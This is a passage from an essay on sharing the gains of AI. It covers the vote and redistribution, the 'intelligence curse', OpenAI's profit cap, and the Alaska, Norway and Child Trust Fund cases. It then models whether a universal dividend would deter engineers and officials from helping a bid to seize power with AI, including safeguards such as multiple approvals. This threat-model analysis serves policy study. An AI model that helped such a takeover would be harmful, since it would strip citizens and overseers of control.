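If threats of revolution are rare, money alone won't prevent one, so the elite has to give up control of taxes by extending the vote. If threats are frequent, the poor can trust the elite to keep paying them. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may be why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state while its old rulers kept power, whereas Britain and France extended the vote. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes that they later corrected their formal statement of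 the result about threat frequency, so exactly how frequent threats must be for the poor to trust the elite is less certain than the general argument.

Britain's history fits the theory fairly well. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1832 reform, said he wanted to prevent the need for a revolution. After two more extensions of the vote, the income Gini in England and Wales fell from 0.627 in 1871 to 0.443 in 1901. Taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to almost 19 percent in 1927.

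The vote guarantees people a say in redistribution, but it doesn't guarantee them a particular sum. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) describes the welfare state as a "commitment technology" that still needs constant political work. In 2019 the United States and Finland had almost the same inequality before taxes and benefits, with Gini coefficients of 0.505 and 0.512. After taxes and benefits, the American figure was 0.395 and the Finnish one 0.273.

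AGI could push q towards zero. A strike works because owners need workers, and a revolution is more likely to succeed if soldiers refuse to fire on the crowd. If machines replaced both workers and soldiers, neither threat would be strong. The elites in the model at least pay while they are afraid, but if an AI dividend were due to start only after AGI, people might not receive even the first payment.

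People in democracies already have the vote, which is the model's solution. The danger for them is that governments might stop responding to how they vote.

### When rulers no longer need workers

Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that this could happen. In their view, governments and large companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money, as taxpayers or employees, and because they can threaten the position of those in charge by voting or rebelling. A government that taxes wages gains from building schools and roads, because educated people with good transport earn more. If AI did the work, money spent on schools would bring the government no extra revenue.

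Drago and Laine compare this with the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Rulers who get their money from oil or minerals have less reason to educate their people. The AI version could be worse. Oil wells still need some workers, and a government that expects its oil to run out has a reason to develop other industries. AI would need no workers and would give governments no such reason. A country that taxed its AI companies to pay for a basic income might also fall behind rivals that didn't.

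They suggest tracking the share of a government's revenue that comes from AI companies to tell whether the curse has begun. In 2022 the average rich country got 11.5 percent of its revenue from corporate taxes. Norway gets about 30 percent from oil, and Saudi Arabia about 75 percent. As the share from AI companies grows, a government will depend less on its citizens' work.

The evidence from oil states is more mixed than the word "curse" suggests. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both had autocrats who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very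 poor. Neither ruler had much need for workers, so the need for workers can't explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog expect rulers to spend on the population when they think their survival depends on it. Acemoglu and Robinson make a similar argument.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) overstates the pattern when it lists Oman and Saudi Arabia among states where most citizens live in abject poverty. It more reasonably advises governments to pass taxes on AI before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a slower decline, in which elections continue but citizens contribute less to the state, so the state loses less by weakening their power.

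Established democracies have done better with oil. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries with fairly strong democracies beforehand did not. This is only partly encouraging for the United States or Britain, because people in the democracies that found oil kept working and paying taxes, and no democracy has yet had to survive once it no longer needed its citizens' labour.

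### From donations to off switches

If citizens can't rely on the government's need for workers, they might rely on owning something themselves. Trammell and Ho rank the main schemes by how much control over capital each gives citizens.

| Scheme | What citizens control |
|---|---|
| Donations by the rich | Nothing; owners pay for as long as they choose to |
| Universal basic income | Their votes for the lawmakers who tax the owners |
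| Sovereign wealth fund | Their votes for a government that also votes the shares |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares, with any dividends and votes |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Particular machines, which they can direct, shut down or even destroy |

A fund has an advantage over a tax if a company moves abroad, because shareholders can still collect dividends. Personal shares also remove the government as a go-between. Trammell and Ho admit that this ranking isn't strict. A democratic fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more influence than millions of small shareholders who never voted.

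They include kill switches mainly to illustrate the far end of the scale. After AGI, people could switch off machines as workers today withhold their labour by striking. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) has a milder version, in which each citizen would hold a unique key to a portion of the country's computing power. Only that citizen could activate the portion or lease it to someone else.

A key would give people something to bargain with, but one person's portion would be too small to matter, so they would need to act together, as unions do. Someone who had leased out a key for ten years would have nothing to withhold until the lease ended. Chips also wear out, and whoever controlled a data centre could replace them with chips that needed no key. The scheme would therefore need laws and inspectors to enforce it, and people could trust it only as much as they trusted those laws and inspectors.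 Kill switches on power stations would be far more dangerous, as Trammell and Ho acknowledge, because the electricity could be cut off in a quarrel or by a hacker.

Trammell and Ho also doubt that people need this much control. Nearly every developed country already makes large payments to people whose labour employers don't value highly, including many who are old, disabled or destitute. Rich taxpayers keep funding these payments partly because they also fund the legal system that punishes anyone who cheats. Each taxpayer pays because the others do, and this arrangement could continue after AGI.

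Disabled people who have never worked are a better test of this comparison than old people, who vote in large numbers, have often paid taxes for decades, and belong to a group most workers hope to join. Disabled people who have never worked are a minority in every country, yet rich countries support them, so governments evidently have reasons to support people other than needing their labour. After AGI the recipients would be a majority of voters, which should help them. But the money would come from a few very rich owners, who would have far more to gain by escaping the tax than any taxpayer has today. Trammell and Ho themselves see why people might want a stronger guarantee.

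### Sharing ownership before power shifts

In the *Noema* essay *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Huang and Manning conclude that governments should spread the means of earning now instead of planning to redistribute income later. They criticise universal basic income and the Windfall Clause for acting too late, because by the time profits are large enough to need sharing, the companies may be too powerful for anyone else to make them pay.

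This is a little unfair to the Windfall Clause, because a firm would sign it early. But somebody would still have to enforce it decades later.

Huang and Manning's favourite precedent is the GI Bill of 1944, which gave American veterans education and access to loans for houses and businesses. For AI, they propose training, electricity and internet access in poor countries, public computing power, and funds that hold AI companies' shares. Much of this list depends on human skills keeping their value. A course in using AI would be worth little to a worker once AI could do the whole job. Growiec and colleagues conclude from their survey of proposals that only policies that share out capital, or the income from it, are likely to reduce inequality for long after full automation. Of Huang and Manning's proposals, only the share funds and the public computing power do that.

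Owning assets early can also make a political settlement last. Acemoglu and Robinson (2001), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, note that a rich elite has a reason to overthrow a democracy that taxes it heavily. Argentina adopted universal male suffrage in 1912 and then had coups in 1930, 1955 and 1976. If poor people already own land or have a good education, they have less need to tax the rich, so the rich have less to gain from a coup.

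South Korea redistributed about half of its farmland in its 1949 reform, and Taiwan about a quarter between 1949 and 1953, according to their earlier paper. Both governments feared a communist revolution. The two countries stayed fairly equal for decades, even though neither became a democracy until much later. Farmers who owned land did not need the government to stay afraid of revolution and keep paying them each year.

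Acemoglu and Robinson warn that attempting radical reform can be dangerous because elites who see it coming may act first, as in the coups in Guatemala in 1954 and Chile in 1973. AI companies would be more likely to use lawyers than force, but they too would fight hardest before a law passed.

### OpenAI's cap on profits

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In March 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money. It announced that the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion. Any return above the cap would go to the nonprofit, whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

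Drago and Laine noticed in April 2025 that OpenAI was already working to remove this cap. The next month Altman told employees that the cap had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. Investors were also pressing for the change. SoftBank, which had agreed to lead a $40 billion investment, could cut the sum to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

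OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. Investors now hold ordinary shares with no cap. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company, then worth roughly $130 billion. It also received a warrant for more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

Whether the nonprofit lost money depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Leaving aside the warrant, suppose the caps for all investors and employees had totaled $1 trillion.

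| Total that OpenAI eventually pays out | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The new arrangement is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI is merely very successful, but much worse if OpenAI comes to earn a large part of the world's income. People in the personal race fear that outcome, and the cap was designed for it.

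The cap failed because OpenAI could change it with the agreement of people who mostly wanted it gone. Humanity was the intended beneficiary but was not a party to any contract. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, could have objected, but they let the plan go ahead after negotiating conditions. An outside trust with a contract, as O'Keefe and colleagues proposed for the Windfall Clause, could at least have sued.

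The cap was also most likely to be dropped just as it became valuable. In 2019 few people expected OpenAI to reach it, so it cost investors little. By 2025 investors were putting in tens of billions of dollars, and a limit on their gains had become a serious obstacle.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaskan voters put the Permanent Fund into the state constitution in 1976. At least a quarter of the state's oil royalties must go into it, and the legislature can't spend the principal. The dividend, which began in 1982, has weaker protection because it depends on an ordinary law, with a formula based on the fund's average earnings over five years.

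Oil prices fell sharply after 2014 and left Alaska with a large deficit. In June 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed $666 million of the $1.36 billion that legislators had approved for dividends. Each eligible resident received $1,022 that year instead of about $2,050.

State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former senators sued, and in August 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in *Wielechowski v. State*. The state constitution mostly forbids lawmakers to reserve revenue for a particular purpose in advance. The court held that the 1976 amendment made an exception for deposits into the fund but not for dividends. The legislature therefore has to approve the dividend every year, whatever the formula requires, and the governor can veto it.

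In a 1999 advisory vote, 83 percent of Alaska voters opposed using some of the fund's earnings to pay for government. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising to restore the full dividend, but the legislature approved only $1,606 for 2019, about half of what the formula would have paid.

The amount of Alaska's dividend now depends on yearly bargaining. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, reports that Alaskans received more than $3,200 each in 2022 and that the 2026 dividend is $1,200. The fund has grown to $91 billion and now also helps pay for the state budget. An equal split among roughly 740,000 residents would give each about $123,000, and this year's dividend is about 1 percent of that share. The dividend now buys roughly a third of what the first $1,000 dividend bought in 1982.

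Alaska's constitution protected the capital but left the payments to politicians, who cut them when they needed the money for something else. That is still a better record than most promises have, because the state has paid a dividend every year for more than four decades. Residents could reasonably count on getting something, but they could not safely plan to live on a sum that a governor can halve at short notice.

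A federal AI fund could have the same weakness, since the Sanders bill also leaves the payments to later votes.

### Norway's spending rule

Norway claimed the resources under its part of the seabed in 1963, before anyone had found oil there. No company had yet made a fortune it could use to resist the claim. Huang and Manning note that the state now taxes oil profits at 78 percent. Parliament created the oil fund in 1990, and the government made the first deposit in 1996.

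Since 2001, Norway has followed a rule that, over time, the government should spend only the fund's expected return after inflation. It first estimated that return at 4 percent a year and lowered the estimate to 3 percent in 2017. In early 2025 the fund held over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per Norwegian, according to Drago and Laine. Three percent of that is about $9,000 per person a year, which goes to public services and other government spending instead of individual cheques.

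The rule has no special legal force. It began as a government guideline with broad support in parliament, and a simple majority could drop it. Governments have spent more in bad years, including 2009 and 2020, as the rule allows. Yet they returned to it afterward, and the fund kept growing.

Norway kept to the rule without a constitutional guarantee because the main parties agreed on it, the government publishes the figures and voters can easily see when it overspends. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, doubts that other countries could easily copy this. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and newspapers that watched the government.

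A country that already has such institutions might manage an AI fund equally well. But Norway has had an easier task than a government would have after AGI. Norwegians still earn wages, so a smaller transfer from the fund would mean higher taxes or fewer services, not destitution. They also pay most of the country's taxes, which gives the government a reason to listen to them.

### Britain's Child Trust Fund

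Britain's Child Trust Fund gave each child an account that the government could not easily take back. Every eligible child born from September 2002 received £250, or £500 in a poorer family, and was due a similar sum at age seven. The money belonged to the child, who could withdraw it at 18.

The government that took office after the May 2010 election wanted to reduce a large budget deficit. It stopped the payments at age seven from that August and closed the scheme to children born after January 2, 2011. Children who already had accounts kept them.

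A child born in October 2002 therefore received both payments, and a child born in 2004 received only the first. The government had promised both payments equally publicly, but it could cancel the second without taking money out of anyone's account. A child born in 2012 received nothing, and children born that late had no account to defend and could not vote.

Many owners also don't know they have an account, so it can't make them less anxious about the future. If parents did not use the voucher for the first payment, the tax authority opened an account for the child. In September 2024 it reported that about 671,000 people aged 18 to 22 had not claimed their money, worth an average of £2,212 each and about £1.5 billion in all.

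Britain's experience supports the case for personal capital over a yearly payment. People kept the money already held in their own names through a change of government and a budget crisis, but lost the instalments due later. Alaska similarly preserved its fund's principal but not the full dividend. Norway shows that a government can also keep a promise about future payments, but only under unusually good conditions. Four cases can't show how often such promises fail, and in all four the beneficiaries' labour still had value.

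### What 69 percent of Americans supported

A poll seemed to show that Americans were ready for a very large public stake in AI. The survey company Verasight questioned 1,690 adults on June 18 and 19, 2026, and split them at random into two groups. It told the 849 people in one group that a senator had proposed making AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public," then asked whether they supported or opposed the proposal (Verasight, *June 2026 AI Survey*, 2026). In this group, 21 percent supported it strongly and 48 percent somewhat, for the total of 69 percent reported in headlines.

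The other 841 people read the same question with Bernie Sanders named as the senator, and 64 percent supported the proposal. Tilo (2026), in *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*, treats this as a small drop, but the drop may not be real, because five points is about the difference chance could produce between two groups of this size.

The poll did not offer "don't know" as an answer, so people who had never thought about the idea still had to choose a side. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists survey wording among several reasons for caution. An earlier poll, Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (February 2025), asked about a federal sovereign wealth fund in general and offered "not sure" as an answer. It found 36 percent in favour, 37 percent against and 27 percent unsure, and three quarters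 did not claim to know what such a fund was. Opinion may also have changed in the 16 months between the polls, and a fund that takes shares from AI companies may be more popular than a general one.

Even if the 69 percent figure is accurate, it measures what people want rather than what they expect. The question did not mention a dividend, and Verasight did not ask whether people thought the bill would pass or whether they would ever receive money. A person can support a law, doubt that Congress will pass it and keep looking for a job at an AI company.

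Other answers in the same survey suggest a good deal of distrust. 43 percent thought AI companies designed their proposals for regulation mainly to benefit themselves, and only 9 percent thought the companies mainly wanted to protect the public. When asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 30 percent chose the government, 14 percent chose Anthropic, and the rest felt too unfamiliar with the situation to say. These questions were about safety, so the answers only hint at how far people would trust the government or an AI company to pay a dividend.

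Many people seem to think the problem is close. In Verasight's *68% of Americans expect AI to cause widespread job losses* (2026), a poll of 1,000 adults in May, 68% expected these losses within ten years. A more useful survey would ask how likely people think they are to receive a given yearly sum after AGI, and whether they would choose a different job if they were certain of receiving it.

Broad support makes a law more likely to pass and last. Alaska's 1999 vote probably helped protect the dividend for a time. But the 83 percent majority in that vote did not prevent the veto 17 years later, so a cautious person would not treat 69 percent support in a poll as a guarantee.

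### Choosing now and waiting for the money

People are choosing careers and investments now, but the payments would start years later. If Congress passed a law in 2027 promising everyone a dividend from 2035, the law would have to survive four congressional elections and two presidential ones before the first payment. If each new Congress had a 10 percent chance of repealing it, the law would have about a 66 percent chance of lasting until 2035.

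An engineer has to decide in 2027 whether to take a job at an AI company. Suppose that after AGI everyone has at least $10,000 a year, the promised dividend adds $50,000 (the unusually large amount from the earlier example), and shares from the AI job would add another $40,000.

| | Congress keeps the promise | Congress breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer takes the job | $100,000 | $50,000 |
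| The engineer stays put | $60,000 | $10,000 |

For an engineer who fears poverty and has the −1/c utility described earlier, the job is worth 12 times as much if Congress breaks the promise as if it keeps it. A guaranteed dividend would therefore remove 92 percent of the engineer's financial reason to take the job. With a 66 percent chance that Congress keeps the promise, the dividend removes only 60 percent. That is still a large effect, so even an imperfect promise is useful, but the remaining financial reason to take the job is nearly five times as strong as it would be with a guaranteed dividend.

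The households in Maresca's model don't doubt the promise. If they gave a promise of equal sharing only a 20 percent chance, their extra reason to save would fall by about a fifth, provided nothing else changed. For most people, a vague proposal from a company or a senator probably deserves even less weight.

The choice is also hard to reverse. If the engineer turns the job down and Congress repeals the law in 2033, the chance to earn the shares may be gone. Private wealth isn't safe either, but people who trust their own shares more than a public promise have a reason to acquire shares first and hope for the dividend as well.

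Paying a small dividend now would help people judge whether the government was serious, and would give them something to lose if a later Congress tried to end it. But the payments would be too small to replace the money people hoped to make, and would show only that the government could afford to keep a small promise.

A stronger option would be to put shares in people's names now and lock them until AGI arrives. A later government would then have to take people's property to break the promise. But somebody would have to decide when AGI had arrived, and a government that wanted to keep share prices high would have a reason to say it hadn't. A rule that released the shares once wages fell below, say, 40 percent of business income would leave less room for argument.

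## Whether a universal stake would keep people from siding with the controller of AI

An engineer who trusts the government to pay everyone a dividend might turn down a job at an AI company. One who already works there could face a harder choice if the head of the company, or a faction in the government, tried to take over the country with AI systems and asked for the engineer's help.

An engineer might support someone's bid to control AI for a reward, or from fear of what the winner will do to people who stayed out. A universal stake in AI's gains could weaken both motives. How much it weakens them depends mainly on whether supporters lose the stake if the bid fails, and whether bystanders keep it if the bid succeeds.

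### Whom a ruler has to pay

Selectorate theory explains why some rulers share widely and others enrich a few friends. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, describe every government by the sizes of two groups. The *selectorate* (S) is everyone with a say in choosing the leader. The *winning coalition* (W) is the smallest group of them whose support keeps the leader in power. In a democracy the selectorate is all the voters and the coalition is large, while in a dictatorship the coalition may be a handful of generals.

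A leader can reward supporters with private goods, such as bribes and monopolies, or with public goods, such as fair courts, which benefit everyone. For example, a leader might have $1,000 to spend either on payments to supporters or on a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If the leader needs only 10 supporters, they would prefer the payments, which come to $100 each, but if the leader needs 100, the payments fall to $10 each and they would prefer the public good. The two options are worth the same to each supporter when the leader needs 50.

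A cash dividend is easier to take away than fair courts, because a ruler can stop paying everyone outside their coalition and divide the savings among those inside it. The Sanders fund's $350 billion a year would give each American about $1,030. A ruler who needed the support of only 10,000 people could instead give each of them $35 million a year.

AI could reduce the coalition a ruler needs to the people who control the AI systems. *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services, and that officials everywhere use their own judgment when they apply the rules. If AI systems did this work, a ruler would no longer need these staff and officials, and a universal dividend would depend on the goodwill of a ruler who gained nothing by paying it.

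Rulers can also hurt everyone a little and then help their supporters. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe African governments that forced farmers to sell their crops to a state board below the world price, then gave cheap loans, seed and fertiliser to the farmers they favoured. A higher price would have helped every farmer, including the government's opponents. The controllers of AI could similarly keep the dividend low and reserve the best AI systems for people loyal to them.

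The same theory explains why small coalitions stay loyal. A supporter who deserts the leader for a challenger can't be sure of a place in the challenger's lasting coalition. In the model, the chance is W/S, the number of supporters a ruler needs divided by the size of the selectorate. If a ruler needs 10 people out of a selectorate of 1,000, a deserter has a 1 percent chance of keeping a privileged place, so the challenger has to offer a lot up front.

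A would-be controller of AI begins as a challenger, which should make it harder to recruit people for a takeover. Helpers would also have reason to doubt that they would be needed afterwards. Seizing power might take 1,000 engineers, officers and officials, while keeping it might take only ten people and their machines. A helper who understood this would expect a 1 percent chance of still being useful, and that might deter them more than a modest dividend from a universal stake.

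Small coalitions seem to be better for rulers than for their countries. In *Political Instability as a Source of Growth* (2000), Bueno de Mesquita calculates that the most autocratic leaders of the past two centuries held office for 6.7 years on average, and the most democratic for 3.0. But an economy worth $10 billion in 1961 would have grown to $58.6 billion by 2000 at the typical rate under the most democratic governments, and to only $28.9 billion under the most autocratic. Rulers may also become less generous with time. In *Political Life Cycles*, Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita find that leaders provide fewer public goods the longer they stay in power, while private rewards make up a growing share of what they still provide.

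Political scientists disagree about how well the data support the theory. In *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, Clarke and Stone (2008) argue that the original statistical tests suffered from omitted variable bias, so the effects attributed to coalition size may have come from something else. In *A new indicator of coalition size*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) introduce a new measure and compare it with eight common ways of classifying governments. Regardless of this dispute, a fixed sum gives each person more when fewer people share it.

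### What a supporter could gain and lose

The engineer's decision can be reduced to five quantities, each measured by how much it matters to the engineer:

- q is the chance that the bid for control succeeds.
- R is what a supporter gets if it succeeds.
- r is what a bystander gets if it succeeds.
- P is the penalty for having supported a bid that fails.
- D is the universal dividend, which continues if the bid fails.

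If supporters of a failed bid forfeit the dividend, joining is worth qR − (1 − q)P, and staying out is worth qr + (1 − q)D. The engineer therefore joins when:

q(R − r) > (1 − q)(P + D)

If supporters keep the dividend even after a failed bid, D drops out of the formula. The table assumes that a supporter ends up 100 better off than a bystander if the bid succeeds, that the penalty is 20 and that the dividend is worth 50.

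| Chance of success | Expected gain from joining | Expected loss if supporters forfeit the dividend | Expected loss if everyone keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 | 49 | 14 |
| 80% | 80 | 14 | 4 |

A dividend that supporters can lose raises the minimum chance of success at which the engineer would join from 17 to 41 percent. At a 30 percent chance, the engineer therefore refuses if the dividend is at risk and joins if it isn't. At 80 percent, the engineer joins either way. A dividend that supporters keep whatever they do doesn't affect this decision, unless the extra money makes the reward less attractive.

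A dividend therefore deters people best while the bid still looks unlikely to succeed. With the same reward and penalty, the dividend would have to be worth 23 to deter someone who gave the bid a 30 percent chance of success, 80 at 50 percent, and 380 at 80 percent.

The dividends that politicians have proposed are tiny compared with what a successful controller could offer. Suppose an engineer would receive $1 million a year if a bid for control succeeded and would lose only their dividend if it failed. If the engineer values every dollar equally, the risk of losing $1,030 a year would deter them only if the bid had less than about a 0.1 percent chance of success. The risk of losing the $1.6 million dividend in *AI 2040* would deter them at any chance below 62 percent.

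Losing the dividend also adds little to a punishment that is already severe, and someone in prison for life would have little use for the money. If a failed bid meant decades in prison, with a penalty of 200 instead of 20, the engineer would join if the chance of success were above 67 percent without the dividend and above 71 percent with it.

Much of the help that a controller needs might be legal. An engineer could give the chief executive private access to a powerful system, or an auditor could decide not to ask an awkward question. If they had broken no law, they would lose nothing when the bid for control failed, so they would stand to gain by helping, however small the chance of success.

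A government could widen the rules for cancelling dividends to cover people who give ambiguous help to a takeover, but this would give it a dangerous power over everyone else. An official who could cancel the dividend of anyone who "supported a takeover" could threaten strikers, journalists or the opposition. The safest rule would probably require a criminal conviction for a narrow list of offences. This would miss most of the ambiguous help, but a wider rule could give a future controller a way to make everyone obey.

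### Many helpers and one outcome

People deciding whether to help a takeover have little reason to weigh the harm it would do, because one person's help rarely determines whether it succeeds. Suppose a takeover would leave an engineer worse off by 100, and the engineer's help raises its chance of success by one in 10,000. Helping then adds only 0.01 to the engineer's expected loss, while joining a takeover with a 30 percent chance of success raises their expected reward by 30. Thousands of people could therefore help a takeover that they all hope will fail.

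People's expectations can also affect whether the bid succeeds. If supporters forfeit the dividend and most people put the chance of success at 30 percent, they stay out and the chance falls further. If a rumour raises their estimate to 50 percent, they join and the chance rises. The dividend raises this tipping point from 17 to 41 percent. This would help early on, but it would not bring people back once they expected the bid to win.

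A few people might have much more influence. Suppose one person holds the password to the most powerful systems, so the bid has a 60 percent chance of success with their help and a 10 percent chance without it. Let R be 100 and r be zero, with the penalty and dividend as before. Joining is worth 52 to this person. Refusing is worth 45, because they would have a 90 percent chance of keeping the dividend. For an ordinary helper who cannot change the 60 percent chance, refusing is worth only 20.

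The dividend thus gives the password holder a much stronger reason to refuse, but it is not quite enough here, and a controller could pay one crucial person far more than 100. Bribing everyone would be harder if the system required five separate approvals. Each of the five could then stop the bid alone, so each would know that refusing protected the dividend. This rule would also work against someone who cared nothing about money, as long as one of the other four was honest.

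### Joining out of fear

So far R − r has been 100, but that difference can have different causes. Supporters might receive a fortune while bystanders live as before. Or supporters might get a modest reward of 20 while bystanders lose their homes and savings, an outcome worth −80. The formula gives the same result in both cases, but in the second, most people would be joining to protect themselves.

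A guarantee that the victor would honour could weaken this second motive. If it raised the bystander's outcome from −80 to zero, the engineer would gain only 20 by joining. If supporters of a failed bid forfeited their dividend, the engineer would then join only if the chance of success was above 78 percent, compared with 41 percent without the guarantee. Even if they kept the dividend, the threshold would be 50 percent.

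A guarantee can also reduce the appeal of a large reward. Suppose bystanders are guaranteed $60,000 a year whoever wins, while supporters get $10 million a year if the bid succeeds and $10,000 if it fails. The table uses the utility curves from the earlier discussion of the prize gap.

| How the person values money | Joins if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|
| Linear | 0.5% |
| Logarithmic | 26% |
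| −1/c | 83% |

With a universal stake, the controller would find it very hard to recruit someone who mainly fears poverty, but a person who values the ten-millionth dollar as much as the first would still accept almost any odds.

It is hard to make people believe that a victor would honour the guarantee of a universal stake, because a promise is least credible when the person who made it has just lost power. An ordinary entry in a government database offers little protection against someone who controls the government. Assets held in countries beyond the victor's reach could offer some. AI systems that refused to carry out confiscations would protect people better, but only if the controller could not retrain them.

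A controller might want to reassure bystanders while the outcome is uncertain, so that they don't get involved. But fear also brings in helpers, so a clever controller could promise the public that their dividends are safe while privately warning the officials whose help matters most.

A guarantee that works would also give people less reason to resist a takeover. Suppose someone can reduce a takeover's chance of success by 20 percentage points, at a personal cost of 10. If a successful takeover would replace a dividend worth 50 with an outcome worth −80, resisting gains this person an expected 26, which is more than the cost. If the controller would keep paying the full dividend, resisting gains them nothing. They might still resist because they value freedom or democracy, but not to protect their income.

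A universal stake is most reassuring if it would survive any change of ruler, but that also makes a change of ruler less alarming. This is a serious problem for the argument that sharing protects against takeovers. A government that cared mainly about preventing a takeover would want everyone to know that they would lose the dividend if the takeover succeeded, while a government that cared mainly about protecting people afterwards would want the dividend to continue.

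### Votes after a few weeks of trading

The joining model assumes that people compare outcomes dispassionately. Several studies have instead tested whether owning shares changes people's political loyalties. None concerns AI or an attempt to seize power, so they show at most that ownership can affect which side people take.

Jha and Shayo (2018), in *Valuing Peace*, ran an experiment with 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters before the election of March 2015. They randomly assigned 1,036 of them to receive assets worth about $50 or $100, as shares, index investments or vouchers to buy them. The other 309 were the control group. Most of the assets were tied to Israeli or Palestinian companies or stock indexes. Each week, participants could buy or sell up to a tenth of their holding, and they lost that tenth if they didn't enter a decision.

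The left and right in Israel disagreed mainly over the conflict with the Palestinians. In the control group, 36 percent voted for right-wing parties, which were sceptical of peace talks, and 25 percent voted for left-wing parties, which wanted to restart them. The chance to trade reduced the right's share by 4 to 5 percentage points and raised the left's by 4 to 6. Jha and Shayo found evidence that the effect on voting intentions lasted at least a year.

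Participants seem to have changed their minds because they learned more about the economy, and they became more likely to expect a peace agreement to help it. They had not simply voted to protect their investments. About a third of the treatment group had to give up their assets shortly before the election, and the effect on them was at least as strong. Assets worth $50 also had almost as large an effect as assets worth $100.

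Participants are also unlikely to have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. They answered the political questions in separate, anonymous surveys. When Jha and Shayo asked what researchers could learn from the investment study, only one participant mentioned the election.

Margalit and Shayo ran a similar experiment in England, which they describe in VoxEU's *How financial markets shape social values and political views*. Of the 2,700 adults in their sample, 60 percent had never invested in shares. They gave 1,560 people £50 to invest over six weeks. Some traded shares in real companies such as Apple and Rolls-Royce, while others traded with pretend money or in assets tied to American sports teams.

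Trading moved people to the right on questions about inequality, redistribution and luck. Among people who traded real shares with real money, the shift equalled 11 to 14 percent of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters. Margalit and Shayo could not detect an effect among people who used pretend money, and the sports assets had a small, statistically insignificant effect. The overall shift had largely lasted a year later.

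People who traded real shares also moved to the right on market regulation and taxes. Their support for letting people invest their national insurance savings in the stock market rose by about 7.5 percentage points, from roughly 24 percent. But their views on spending for the unemployed did not change. How well their investments performed seems to have made little difference.

The trading overlapped with the June 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. *Resisting Populism through Financial Market Exposure* (Jha 2026), a later analysis of the same experiment, found that the trading raised the share voting to remain by 2.5 to 3.1 percentage points. That estimate is close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the test looked only for an increase. Shares in companies that showed how the British and European economies depended on each other had a stronger effect than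 American shares. The trading also raised the share of participants who associated the European Union with prosperity by 4.5 points, from 17.2 percent in the control group.

In both countries, a small investment seems to have made people think more about what was good for the companies or the wider economy. A universal stake could therefore help protect lawful government, because a coup would probably be terrible for most businesses. But it could also make people dislike rules that limit AI companies.

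A universal stake might have a weaker effect than the stakes in the experiments, where participants had to think about their investments every week. In the Israeli experiment, 69 percent of those who took up the assets entered a decision at every opportunity. A citizen who gets an annual payment from a national fund might never look at the fund's share price. Personal accounts would be more like the experiments, but a parent who has forgotten about a child's account would not learn much from it.

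### Parliament's investors and Japan's samurai

Shares changed political loyalties in a much more violent setting, 17th-century England. The king had broad powers over foreign trade, and overseas customs grew from 5.2 percent of the Crown's revenue in 1552 to 52.5 percent in 1642. New companies were selling shares in overseas ventures, which let landowners and others outside trade invest. Between 1575 and 1630, 23 percent of members of Parliament did so, according to *Saumitra Jha*, Kinni's (2015) interview with the economist.

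In *Financial Asset Holdings and Political Attitudes*, Jha (2015) used 1,842 biographies of members of Parliament to study which side they took when investors and the king were competing for the same profits. To separate the effect of owning shares from differences in who bought them, he used when shares were offered and when each member could legally sign a contract to buy them. He found that owning shares led moderates with no earlier interest in trade to support reform.

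Jha told Kinni that owning shares made members of Parliament about 20 percentage points more likely to support its supremacy over the king. In 1642 Charles I entered Parliament to arrest five members he considered ringleaders. Jha estimates that four of them would have been royalists if they hadn't owned shares.

This is the best historical evidence that ownership can turn people against a powerful ruler. But the shareholders had a reason to oppose the king because he threatened their profits. If he had promised the companies lucrative monopolies and kept his word, the same shares might have made their owners royalists. The dispute also led to a civil war that killed around 200,000 people, so a change in loyalties does not necessarily bring peace.

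Jha's example of a more peaceful change is Japan, where the new government after 1868 gave samurai bonds in exchange for their feudal rights. Some of those most likely to resist became bankers and invested in local rice and silk merchants, which gave them a reason to want order. The bonds did not win over everyone, and a large samurai rebellion broke out in 1877.

The samurai case is more relevant to a takeover than a dividend for voters is, because the samurai could fight. A universal stake would give a soldier or a senior engineer the same amount as everyone else. If only a few thousand people could make a takeover succeed, a government might guard against one better by giving them good careers, legal protection for refusing orders and a personal stake in the existing system. That would be less equal, and it could look very much like buying the support of a small coalition.

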